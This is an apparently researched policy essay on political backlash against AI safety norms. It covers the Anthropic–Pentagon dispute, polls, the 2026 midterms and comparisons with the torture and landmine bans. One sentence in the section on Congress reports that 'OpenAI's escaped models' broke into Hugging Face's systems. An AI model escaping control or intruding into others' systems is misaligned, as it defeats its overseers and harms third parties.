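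Anthropic refused. That day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for businesses tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted the "lawful use" standard but said the contract contained protections against the same two uses.

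The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts set limits on the military, and that a private supplier should not have a veto over its operations. It also said it had no interest in illegal surveillance. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to choose targets alone, and pointed out that officials may lawfully buy personal data, which AI can assemble into detailed profiles of millions of people. The disagreement is about whether existing law is strict enough. If the law already forbids what Anthropic feared, the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting Anthropic's limits.

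The military had a reason to want AI quickly because of rivalry with China, but it could also turn to a competing supplier, which made punishing Anthropic easier. Neither factor explains why the Pentagon went beyond canceling the contract. Hostility to Anthropic and its ideas seems to have influenced the penalty, if not the original demand. Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism seven months before the administration's wider campaign against the movement.

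The government had punished Anthropic as the NRA punished Smith & Wesson, which nobody in the AI industry had managed to do. But the penalty also prompted competitors to support Anthropic in court, including Microsoft and employees of OpenAI and Google. Such peer support was missing when developers failed to give Britain's institute access to their models. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

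Anthropic had published its weaker scaling policy three days before Hegseth's deadline. The revision did not change the two limits the Pentagon wanted removed, so despite the timing, it seems unlikely to have been a concession.

### A partial turn toward regulation

The Trump administration began to take some AI dangers more seriously within weeks of the Mythos announcement. According to Bullock, officials who had mostly tried to block state safety laws started to discuss licensing frontier models. In June Trump ordered a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test new models' hacking abilities before release. On June 12 the government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public altogether.

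That restriction was stronger than any American safety law allowed, but it did little to establish a norm. Other developers could not tell from it what they had to do to avoid the same treatment, and Anthropic had no chance to contest the decision beforehand. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and would require the government to justify them at a hearing.

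Congress also became more willing to act. In July, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm," according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors cited OpenAI's escaped models, which had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Trump's statements on AI changed direction several times. He called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" in September, then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On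 November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

These remarks are consistent if Trump accepts government control of particular dangers but rejects general duties for developers. None of them restored the reporting requirement he revoked in January 2025. The task force shows that the White House now treats the danger as real, but creating it did not by itself require any developer to do anything.

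Safety advocates had warned about dangerous models for years, but officials acted after seeing what Mythos could do, which suggests that seeing its abilities did more than the warnings to start this change. Rivalry with China gave officials reasons both to build such models and to restrict them, since a model that can break into computer networks is a national advantage and worth keeping from foreigners. An official who supports testing only because of that rivalry might lose interest if the most alarming models turned out to be Chinese.

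Governments also took a small step toward regulating autonomous weapons, one of the two uses at issue between Anthropic and the Pentagon. On November 21, 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules after thirteen years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be binding, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. The talks take place under the same 1980 convention whose consensus rule blocked a ban on landmines, so supporters of a strict ban may eventually have to decide, as Canada did in the 1990s, whether to negotiate a treaty outside it.

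## Whether voters followed the campaign against AI safety

The Trump administration began attacking effective altruism seven weeks before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Voters do not seem to have followed. Large majorities still wanted rules for AI, most industry-backed candidates in close races lost, and almost every town that voted on data centers rejected them. But people had other reasons to vote as they did, including electricity bills, jobs and dislike of President Trump, so the results are weaker evidence of support for safety testing than they first appear.

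### Polls on danger and regulation

Americans' views of AI were worsening long before the campaign. The share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent by March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The next poll in the same series, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put the share at 53 percent in late September.

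Estimates of how many people fear an AI catastrophe depend heavily on the question asked. In a poll that ended on June 3, 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In September, 73 percent told Quinnipiac University that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These figures are compatible because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

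The most widely quoted number comes from a Politico poll of 2,064 adults. As The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports, 17 percent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Together they make up the 63 percent who saw at least a moderate risk. Respondents could attach any probability they liked to "moderate." (The London firm that ran the poll is called Public First, but it is separate from the American super PAC network of that name.)

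Views on regulation are closer to AI safety norms. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best evidence of change over time because the same 1,241 people answered in both the spring and the summer. It asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, asked whether they put safety or innovation first.

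| Poll and dates (2026) | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 17–March 20 | Too little regulation of AI | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19 | Too little regulation of AI | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| Politico, September 13–15 | At least a moderate risk to humanity | 63% | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
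| Politico, September 13–15 | AI is "good enough," so pause development | 48% | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) |
| *Trump and AI*, September 15–16 | Safety before innovation | 76% | 80% | 73% |

Democrats were more worried than Republicans in every row, but the parties did not take opposite sides on any question. Only 8 percent of Americans thought the government had regulated AI too much, and Republicans were barely more likely to think so than Democrats. *Trump and AI* found that nearly three quarters of Republicans still put safety first two days after Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax.

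### How the campaign's arguments fared

Several pollsters have asked people to weigh caution against innovation or competition with China. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development of AI, while 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). In September 2026, 86 percent of Americans surveyed by Quinnipiac University said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development."

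In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Advocates of regulation got similar answers in a June poll, where voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

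Respondents didn't have to give anything up to favor caution, and hardly anyone will tell a pollster that they prefer carelessness. None of these questions described a specific downside of caution, such as a cancer drug arriving two years later or a Chinese model overtaking the best American one. But the polls do show that merely mentioning delay or China isn't enough to turn most people against safety rules.

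A message experiment would be better evidence. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the argument about China, the attack on effective altruism or nothing, then ask everyone the same question about testing. None of these polls did that. A poll by Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group that opposes preemption, came somewhat closer. Democrats in that poll were told that Trump and some Republicans in Congress were the main sponsors of a bill to stop states from regulating AI, and about 7 in 10 wanted their party's leaders to oppose it. But every Democrat who answered heard the same description, so we can't tell how many would have opposed the bill without hearing Trump's name. Researchers could ask voters of both parties the same question with and without the names to learn how quickly voters divide by party once they know who supports a policy.

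The charge of elitism is harder to test. In a Politico poll reported by The Express Tribune, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill everyone believed it, and 26 percent thought they were marketing their products. Yet in a Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Distrust of Silicon Valley could help either side. Attacks on effective altruism encourage people to see AI safety as the project of a strange Silicon Valley elite. But many Americans already distrust the people who build AI, which gives them a good reason to want outsiders to test the models.

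### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The first large electoral test was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and its rival Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, the most in any House primary that year.

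Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The industry had defeated one of the country's best-known authors of an AI safety law, but the winner was not an opponent of such laws. Voters who cared about AI safety did not have to choose Bores, so his defeat is weak evidence of what they thought of the RAISE Act.

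Money does not explain the result well either, since Bores's side outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. The race may still have shown state legislators that sponsoring a testing bill could bring $8 million of hostile advertising in their next campaign. But Sledge suggests that the primary drew so much attention to the industry's money that the industry retreated from public view.

### What happened in November

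The two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, but were far more cautious afterward. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

The table covers the general-election candidates whom Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats.

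| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

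Party predicts these results much better than the source of the money does. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network had supported them. Five of the nine candidates supported by safety money won, compared with one of the four supported by industry money.

Florida's 25th District is the clearest example because the two networks backed candidates from opposing parties there. According to Sataua, Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 on Singer, more than three times what Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent on Moskowitz. Moskowitz, the industry-backed Democrat, won by 51.5 percent to 46.4.

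Democrats won both houses of Congress. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, and Gage later put their House gains at more than forty seats. Democrats already led in polling before the campaign against AI safety began. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, voters preferred a Democratic House by 49 percent to 38 in a poll released on September 10, and by 51 to 39 at the end of the month.

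The wave also inflates the record of the groups that Gage calls AI populists, which attacked candidates close to the industry and won 11 out of 11 times. Two of the groups attacked the same candidate, the Republican senator Jon Husted, so the 11 wins involve only ten candidates. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and some of them would probably have lost without the attacks. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, whose defeat the wave cannot explain.

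South Carolina offers the best evidence that industry money hurt a candidate it supported. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent more there than anywhere else, and Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, used their support against Graham by calling her "Data Center Darline." Andrews won by 51.1 percent to 46.7 in a state where Republicans usually win easily. But without polls from before and after the advertisements, nobody can separate the effect of the insult from the national swing.

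### Why the spending totals differ

Transformer's November figures for the two sides add up to $72.3 million. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, gives a total of $79 million. Both totals cover the primaries and the general election.

Graham's race shows why estimates of the industry's support for a candidate can differ. Transformer puts the total at $3.2 million. Tech Influence Watch puts it at $4.8 million because it adds the spending of American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, to that of Building the Future, a super PAC that favors data centers. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives $4.5 million, based on third-quarter filings. Final reports were not due until December 3, so all three figures were provisional.

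The figures for the Bores primary differ less. Sataua's total about $23 million for the two networks combined, and Sledge's total $21.3 million. None of these differences changes which side spent more on Bores.

### Data centers and the exit poll

*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the data center industry lost all but one of 41 ballot measures in towns and counties across ten states. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Other counts of the measures range from nearly 40 to more than 40, but *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives* (Teale, 2026) also reports only one industry win.

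Many of the margins were very wide. Nearly 80 percent of voters in Joliet, Illinois, opposed letting the city council approve data centers for AI, and the pattern was similar in nearby states and townships. Miller (2026) reports in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* that 83 percent voted no in Chouteau Township, also in Illinois. The Joliet vote was only advisory, but others had legal force, such as the one in Edgewater, Florida, that wrote a ban into the city's charter.

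Places that hold such votes are not typical, because some held them in response to a project that residents already disliked. But national polls suggest that opposition is widespread. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel, the share of respondents who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent between spring and summer, and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans.

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is hard to reconcile with Jain's finding in June that only 6 percent placed AI among their two most important issues. Events in between probably raised the number, but the questions also differ. Voters can call any number of issues a major factor, but when they can pick only two, they have to weigh AI against issues like the cost of living and health care. The exit poll also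 combined AI with data centers, so it grouped voters who feared a rogue model with those who feared a higher power bill.

### Hostility to AI companies and support for safety rules

Most of the reasons people gave for opposing data centers had nothing to do with dangerous models. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution. A company could answer these complaints by generating its own power or building somewhere else, without testing its models more carefully.

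Fear for jobs is similar. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks driving the highway day and night. Such a truck would still take his job if it passed every safety test, and might take it sooner because regulators trusted it.

The two attitudes can also change separately. Opposition to data centers rose by 12 points in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel, but the share of people who wanted more regulation of AI rose by less than 3 points, which could easily be chance. Counting the data center votes as 40 victories for AI safety would therefore be a mistake.

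Polls about specific rules are better evidence, and they also show support for regulation. In an AI Policy Institute survey, 68 percent supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release, including 64 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that a larger survey in political battlegrounds found overwhelming support for a government-designed safety test and a new federal agency to regulate AI.

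Support for rules in principle can weaken when people think about who will enforce them. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of voters in the network's poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. An opponent of a testing law might persuade more voters by saying that officials would bungle the tests than by denying that AI is dangerous.

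The same is true of preemption. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll liked overriding state laws less than any other proposal. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52 percent chose the federal government and only 15 percent chose the states. Many people apparently want national rules without losing the state rules they already have. Sponsors of a bill that replaced strong state rules with weak national ones could exploit that preference by describing it only as a national standard.

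### Did the attacks backfire?

Politico's poll does not show that the campaign strengthened the cause it attacked. Forlini cites the poll's 63 percent figure and writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration turned on effective altruism, but a single poll cannot show growth. Politico's pollsters also collected their answers from September 13 to 15, and Trump made the "hoax" remark on the 14th, so some people answered before they could have heard it. Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay on pacing came days before the poll, and either could have raised concern independently of the White House.

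Quinnipiac University's question about harm in daily life is better for this purpose, and the answers barely changed between March and September. The question is not specifically about catastrophe, and the warnings and the attacks may have canceled each other out. Still, a strong reaction to the campaign would probably have shown up there.

The election supports the idea of a backlash against the industry more than the polls do. Democrats aired advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Candidates pay for advertisements that they expect to work. But these candidates were responding mainly to data centers and the industry's money, and they probably would have run most of the same advertisements even if nobody in Washington had mentioned effective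 altruism. The evidence better fits a campaign that failed to persuade voters than one that drove them to the other side.

### Is AI safety becoming a Democratic cause?

The more worrying interpretation for supporters of safety norms is that AI safety will become a cause that only one party supports. Norms can survive a change of government if both parties accept them, but if only Democrats do, they may last only until Republicans return to power, as President Biden's executive order did.

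Voters had not divided very far along party lines by the fall of 2026. The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who wanted more regulation fell from 24 points in the spring to 22 in the summer, and the gap on data centers fell from 18 to 15. Voters also disagreed about which party would handle AI better. Democrats led by 42 percent to 29 in Quinnipiac University's September poll, but *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll two weeks earlier. In an October Associated Press poll, few people said either party had an advantage.

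Politicians are further apart than voters, at least on data centers. Rouhandeh rated every member of Congress from one (AI skeptic) to five (AI booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, though ratings on other AI questions split less clearly by party. More than half of Republican voters opposed a data center in their own area, so Republican politicians seem to disagree with their voters more than Democratic politicians do.

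Political spending is also dividing along party lines. By late October, groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. A Republican who saw those figures could reasonably conclude that AI safety groups were part of the opposition, even though Public First had tried to avoid this by supporting candidates in both parties.

That strategy did badly in November. Of the five Republicans in the table whom Public First supported, only Ricketts won. The other four defeats do not show that Republican voters dislike safety rules, because Republicans with industry support also lost. Whatever the cause, candidates who lost cannot sponsor a testing bill or persuade colleagues not to interfere with one. Other Republicans may also decide that support from safety groups is worth little.

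Becoming a partisan cause has some advantages. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), Leicht argued that a policy closely tied to one party usually gets a chance to pass when that party wins, and that most of what the party enacts is hard to repeal unless the subject has become extremely politicized. In Leicht's view, AI safety then had the drawbacks of partisanship without the benefits, because Republicans associated it with Democrats and punished it, while Democrats did not care enough to enact it. Democrats have since campaigned against AI companies and won an election, so their lack of interest now looks like a smaller problem.

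The first problem may have grown. Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto any bill that Democrats pass alone, so a federal safety law will need either his signature or many Republican votes. Republican voters have not turned against such laws. In *Trump and AI*, 40 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, 18 percent disapproved, and 42 percent were unsure. If the White House keeps linking safety rules to its opponents, those undecided Republicans are the most likely to follow its lead.

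## Warning signs and sources of resilience compared

The survival of AI safety norms could depend on more than whether Republican voters follow the White House. Political scientists have compared norms that survived an attack with norms that did not, and they disagree about what made the difference. Their findings, along with the fights over women's rights, torture, regional courts and landmines, suggest warning signs for AI safety norms and what might help protect them.

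### Three accounts of how norms decline

Zimmermann and colleagues compared four current, highly disputed norms with two that had completely eroded, according to *Norm Disputes*, a page from PRIF, the Frankfurt institute that ran the project. The disputed norms are the torture ban, the responsibility to protect, the whaling moratorium, and the duty to prosecute people responsible for atrocities, which the International Criminal Court enforces. The two eroded cases are privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to rob enemy merchants, and the transatlantic slave trade.

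Lesch and colleagues read debates in international organizations, newspapers and diplomatic records, and sorted the objections into disputes over application and disputes over validity. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their validity, but they stayed strong when the dispute was about application, unless it became permanent.

Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, asked why some norms die while others only narrow. They developed a theory and illustrated it with six cases, all related to security, according to Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*. Under the theory, the challengers must first be stronger than the defenders. A precise norm then dies if circumstances are changing, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. A vague norm in stable circumstances survives with a narrower scope. Most AI safety norms are vague and their circumstances change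 quickly, so they fall between these two cases.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reexamined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: the bans on torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the expectation that countries formally declare war. Looking over longer periods, they found that none had simply disappeared. Governments had modified or replaced these norms, or no longer needed them. Percy and Sandholtz think norms last because they belong to larger structures. For instance, an official who narrows the torture ban still faces the rest of human rights law. They also object to judging a norm mainly by compliance, which rises and falls.

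### Where the accounts conflict

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a norm's "death." In earlier work, Panke and Petersohn counted the norms on mercenaries and submarine warfare as dead or dying. Percy and Sandholtz reply that norms die only when they "cease to exist in any form," which few do. By that standard, a safety norm can survive in modified form and still be as useless as a dead one. Anthropic's promise to pause, for example, survived February 2026 because the company would still consider a delay under some conditions, but anyone relying on the promise lost most of what it had offered.

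The disagreement about power is more substantial. The United States was the world's strongest country when it challenged the torture ban, yet hardly any other government adopted its position. African governments were much weaker than the International Criminal Court's main supporters, but their challenge spread. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute such differences to whether challengers thought the institutions treated them fairly.

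Lesch and colleagues describe two challenges to international norms that met different responses. In 2006 an American delegation went to Geneva to answer questions from the UN committee on torture, which reviews every member country in the same way. The experts rejected the American definition of torture, but the United States stayed in the process, and its challenge had almost vanished by 2008. That year the African Union asked the UN Security Council to suspend the International Criminal Court's case against Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's president, and the Council merely took note of the request. Kenya and the African Union then tried to change the court's rules and failed. The union told its members not to cooperate with the court over al-Bashir, who made more than 75 trips abroad after his indictment. In 2016 the union called on its members to leave the court, and Burundi left the next year.

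A fair hearing probably helped in Geneva, but the two cases differ in other ways. Al-Bashir and Kenya's leaders faced prosecution, which no committee could impose on American officials. Washington also faced pressure from its allies and its own intelligence agencies. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that the challengers' relative power mattered in the cases of privateering and the slave trade. Fairness may matter more than power only where an institution exists to hear complaints.

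The torture case also complicates the finding about validity, because the American lawyers attacked the ban itself by arguing from presidential power, yet the ban survived internationally. Attacks on a norm's validity seem to be most dangerous when other parties repeat them.

### Five cases side by side

The table rates how well placed each norm was when it was challenged. "Good" means a factor helped the norm, and "bad" means it helped the norm's opponents.

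| | Istanbul Convention | Torture ban (United States) | Southern African tribunal | West African court | Landmine ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of objection | Bad: opponents reject its idea of gender | Mixed: disputed definitions in public, claimed presidential power in secret | Bad: Zimbabwe denied that it legally existed | Mixed: the Gambia wanted limits, not abolition | Mixed: several countries praised the treaty as they left |
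| Enforcement body | Mixed: experts publish reviews | Mixed: a UN committee gives nonbinding advice | Bad: too few judges to take new cases | Good: judges stay until successors arrive | Bad: nobody rules on a country's reasons for leaving |
| Domestic supporters | Mixed: large protests, but too late in Turkey | Good: members of Congress and officials resisted | Bad: poor and scattered | Good: eleven groups, warned in time | Bad: very few legislators |
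| Party alignment | Bad: nationalist and conservative parties lead the opposition | Mixed: a 78–21 Senate vote, then Trump's threats | Not relevant: presidents decided | Not relevant: ministers decided | Bad: most parties agreed to leave |
| Rivals' participation | Not relevant: no race with outsiders | Mixed: most countries had joined, but al-Qaeda ignored it | Not relevant: no race with outsiders | Not relevant: no race with outsiders | Bad: Russia never joined |
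| Cost of exit | Bad: a decree was enough in Turkey | Mixed: open exit would have been embarrassing, but a secret memo was cheap | Bad: Zimbabwe only had to block appointments | Good: changes needed every government's consent | Mixed: easy in peacetime, barred in war |
| Result | One exit, another on hold | Restored in American law | Individuals can no longer sue | Powers intact, some rulings ignored | Five exits |

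Domestic support matches the outcomes best. It was strong in both cases where the norm held or recovered, and weak in the two where the norm weakened most. It is less certain that support caused these outcomes, since people may rally more readily to a norm that still looks possible to save. How damaging it was to exit matches the outcomes nearly as well.

The type of objection predicts less than Zimmermann and colleagues' finding suggests. The landmine ban lost more members than the Istanbul Convention, even though Poland and Estonia spoke of the ban with respect. Whether rivals took part was decisive only in the landmine case, so the table can't show how much it usually matters. But it is the factor closest to AI developers' situation, since they too fear falling behind competitors who accept no limits.

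### Eight things to measure

These cases suggest four warning signs and four protections. Each has at least one case against it.

| Sign or protection | What to measure | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning: breaches pass without criticism | Share of known breaches that others bound by the norm criticize in public | African governments rarely objected to al-Bashir's travels | Six countries objected to Ukraine's suspension of the landmine ban, but Ukraine still uses mines |
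| Warning: opponents reject the norm itself | Share of their statements each year that deny any duty | The whaling ban | The American challenge to the torture ban faded |
| Warning: a definition narrows just before someone needs it to | Days between the new definition and the conduct it permits | The torture memos | Excluding most natural disasters made the responsibility to protect clearer |
| Warning: the enforcer shrinks | Posts vacant past their deadline, and cases or tests completed each year | The southern African tribunal | The West African court worked through years of delayed appointments |
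| Protection: important rivals are bound | Share of the strongest competitors that have accepted the norm | Russia's absence from the landmine ban | Norway stayed in the ban despite its border with Russia |
| Protection: several bodies must agree to leave | Number of separate approvals needed | Latvia's president delayed its exit from the Istanbul Convention | Lithuania needed 85 votes to leave the landmine ban and got 107 |
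| Protection: organized supporters learn of a threat early | Days between a proposal's publication and the decision | The West African court | Six months' notice stopped none of the landmine exits |
| Protection: more than one party supports the norm | Votes by party | The 2015 American statute on interrogation | Turkey's parliament approved the Istanbul Convention with no votes against |

According to the National Intelligence Council's *The Future of International Norms*, a US government forecast, scholars argue that norms are more likely to decay when other countries fail to condemn violations than when violations happen. The forecast also gives an example of condemnation by peers, in which scientists almost everywhere shunned the Chinese scientist He Jiankui after he altered the genes of a pair of twins in 2018. No frontier developer has faced anything similar from its rivals for skipping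 a safety test.

Punishment can also backfire. Hinterleitner (2022) studied politicians in advanced democracies who break political norms and then portray the establishment's response as "excessive retaliation," which makes the defenders look like the real offenders. He concludes that defending a norm, even only in words, can speed its erosion. In laboratory experiments, however, norms decayed when participants couldn't punish violators and held when they could. Criticism from a company's competitors may be less likely to backfire than criticism from politicians, because the company can't easily describe its own industry as a hostile elite.

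Demanding an explanation has a similar drawback. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Charli Carpenter wondered whether activists were wise to press the Obama administration to clarify its policy on killing terrorism suspects. If McKeown was right that openly claiming an exception damages a norm more than breaking it quietly, a government does less harm by pretending to comply than by explaining itself. This is a serious objection to laws that make developers justify every weakened promise. But secrecy would have kept the torture memos in force for longer, and it prevents the norm's supporters from resisting changes because they don't hear about them.

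Two other protections have less evidence behind them. The first is a fair hearing for objectors. The southern African case counts against it, because Zimbabwe's neighbors gave its complaints a full review and Zimbabwe used the time to disable the tribunal. The second is a set of related rules that would remain if one of them fell. Jeffrey Lantis and Carmen Wunderlich argue that cohesive, legally binding clusters of norms protect the norms within them from challenge, according to the abstract in the Peace Research Center Prague's *New article by Carmen Wunderlich*. Lithuania's continuing duties under the older protocol on mines fit this argument. But opponents of the Istanbul Convention extended their distrust to a treaty on workplace harassment, so hostility to one norm can also spread to related ones.

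Most of the warning signs would detect gradual decline better than sudden collapse. In an article also called *How Norms Die*, the political scientists Tanisha Fazal and Seva Gunitsky distinguish small violations that gradually weaken a norm from quick reversals, when powerful countries stop seeing a practice as legitimate. Colonialism, for example, lasted for centuries and then lost acceptance soon after the Second World War. A disaster involving AI or a change of view in the US government could similarly strengthen or weaken AI safety norms within weeks.

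### Four AI safety norms in December 2026

The next table applies the list to AI. The ratings for the warning signs are "good" when the sign is mostly absent.

| | Published safety frameworks | Outside testing | Promises to pause | State statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of breaches | Mixed: outsiders criticize thin frameworks, rivals seldom do | Mixed: journalists noticed missing access, rivals did not complain | Unknown: no clear test of a promise yet | Unknown: incident reports are secret |
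| Rejection of the norm itself | Good: most critics accept some disclosure | Mixed: many dispute the method, some attack the testers | Bad: critics cite China against any delay | Mixed: some opponents want federal duties, others want none |
| Convenient redefinition | Bad: Anthropic narrowed a standard eight days before using it | Mixed: Illinois audits will check legal compliance, not safety itself | Bad: OpenAI and Anthropic both added conditions about rivals | Mixed: New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases |
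| Strength of the enforcer | Good: California and the EU can impose fines | Good: government institutes still test models | Bad: no American regulator can order a pause | Good: New York is adding staff |
| Rivals bound | Mixed: leading American developers are, most Chinese ones are not | Mixed: access is voluntary, though CAISI has tested Chinese models | Bad: each developer sets its own terms | Mixed: the laws reach large American developers |
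| Approvals needed to weaken it | Mixed: one company can loosen its framework, but only legislators can end the duty to publish | Bad: a company can usually stop cooperating alone | Bad: a company can rewrite its promise alone | Good: repeal or preemption needs legislation |
| Notice to supporters | Mixed: California requires publication, but not beforehand | Mixed: California requires disclosure at each release | Mixed: changes were public but already final | Good: legislatures debate changes openly |
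| Support across parties | Good: the House sponsors came from both parties | Good: Trump backs voluntary tests and most voters want more | Mixed: voters in both parties are divided | Mixed: the Senate defended state laws 99 to 1, but Democratic-led states passed all three |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because the factors are not equally important and a single weakness can be enough for backlash to succeed, as it was with the southern African tribunal.

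Companies are more likely to keep their published frameworks in name while making them shorter and looser, as Panke and Petersohn expect of vague norms, than to repeal them openly, which is a small risk. Researchers could check every framework change since January 2026 for the pattern in the torture memos, where a definition was narrowed just before someone needed the narrower version. Frequent changes that tighten standards, or that come long before a release, would be evidence against this kind of weakening.

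A developer can weaken outside testing by sharing less, without anyone campaigning against it. The British and American institutes' access would be more secure if a developer that ended it risked losing something, such as a government contract. Illinois's audits should help from 2028 unless Congress preempts them first. The clearest warning sign would be a leading developer releasing a major model without outside testing while its competitors said nothing.

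Promises to pause are the most vulnerable, and the landmine ban is the closest comparison. Giving up mines is hardest for a government when an armed neighbor threatens it, and pausing is hardest for a company when a rival is about to overtake it. The European Union's power to seek a model's withdrawal gives some protection outside the United States, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would go further. Percy and Sandholtz would probably say that such orders replaced the norm rather than killed it. The orders would be better for safety than a promise that each company interprets for itself.

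State statutes are the hardest of the four to weaken quietly. But one act of Congress could override all three frontier laws at once, so having three adds less protection than it seems. A lawsuit by one of the new enforcement offices would be better evidence of the laws' strength than another legislature copying the text.

### Why precise wording can help and hurt

Panke and Petersohn's theory poses a problem for anyone drafting a safety law. Precise rules are easier to enforce because everyone can recognize a breach. For example, California's fifteen-day deadline for reporting incidents makes it easy to tell when a report is late.

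A government that can't accept a precise rule can't adopt a looser interpretation of it instead. The five governments that wanted mines left the landmine ban because they could not reinterpret it, whereas American officials who wanted to waterboard prisoners could claim to respect the ban on torture by reinterpreting "severe" pain. The vague word helped keep the United States formally committed to the norm, but prisoners lost the protection the norm was supposed to give them.

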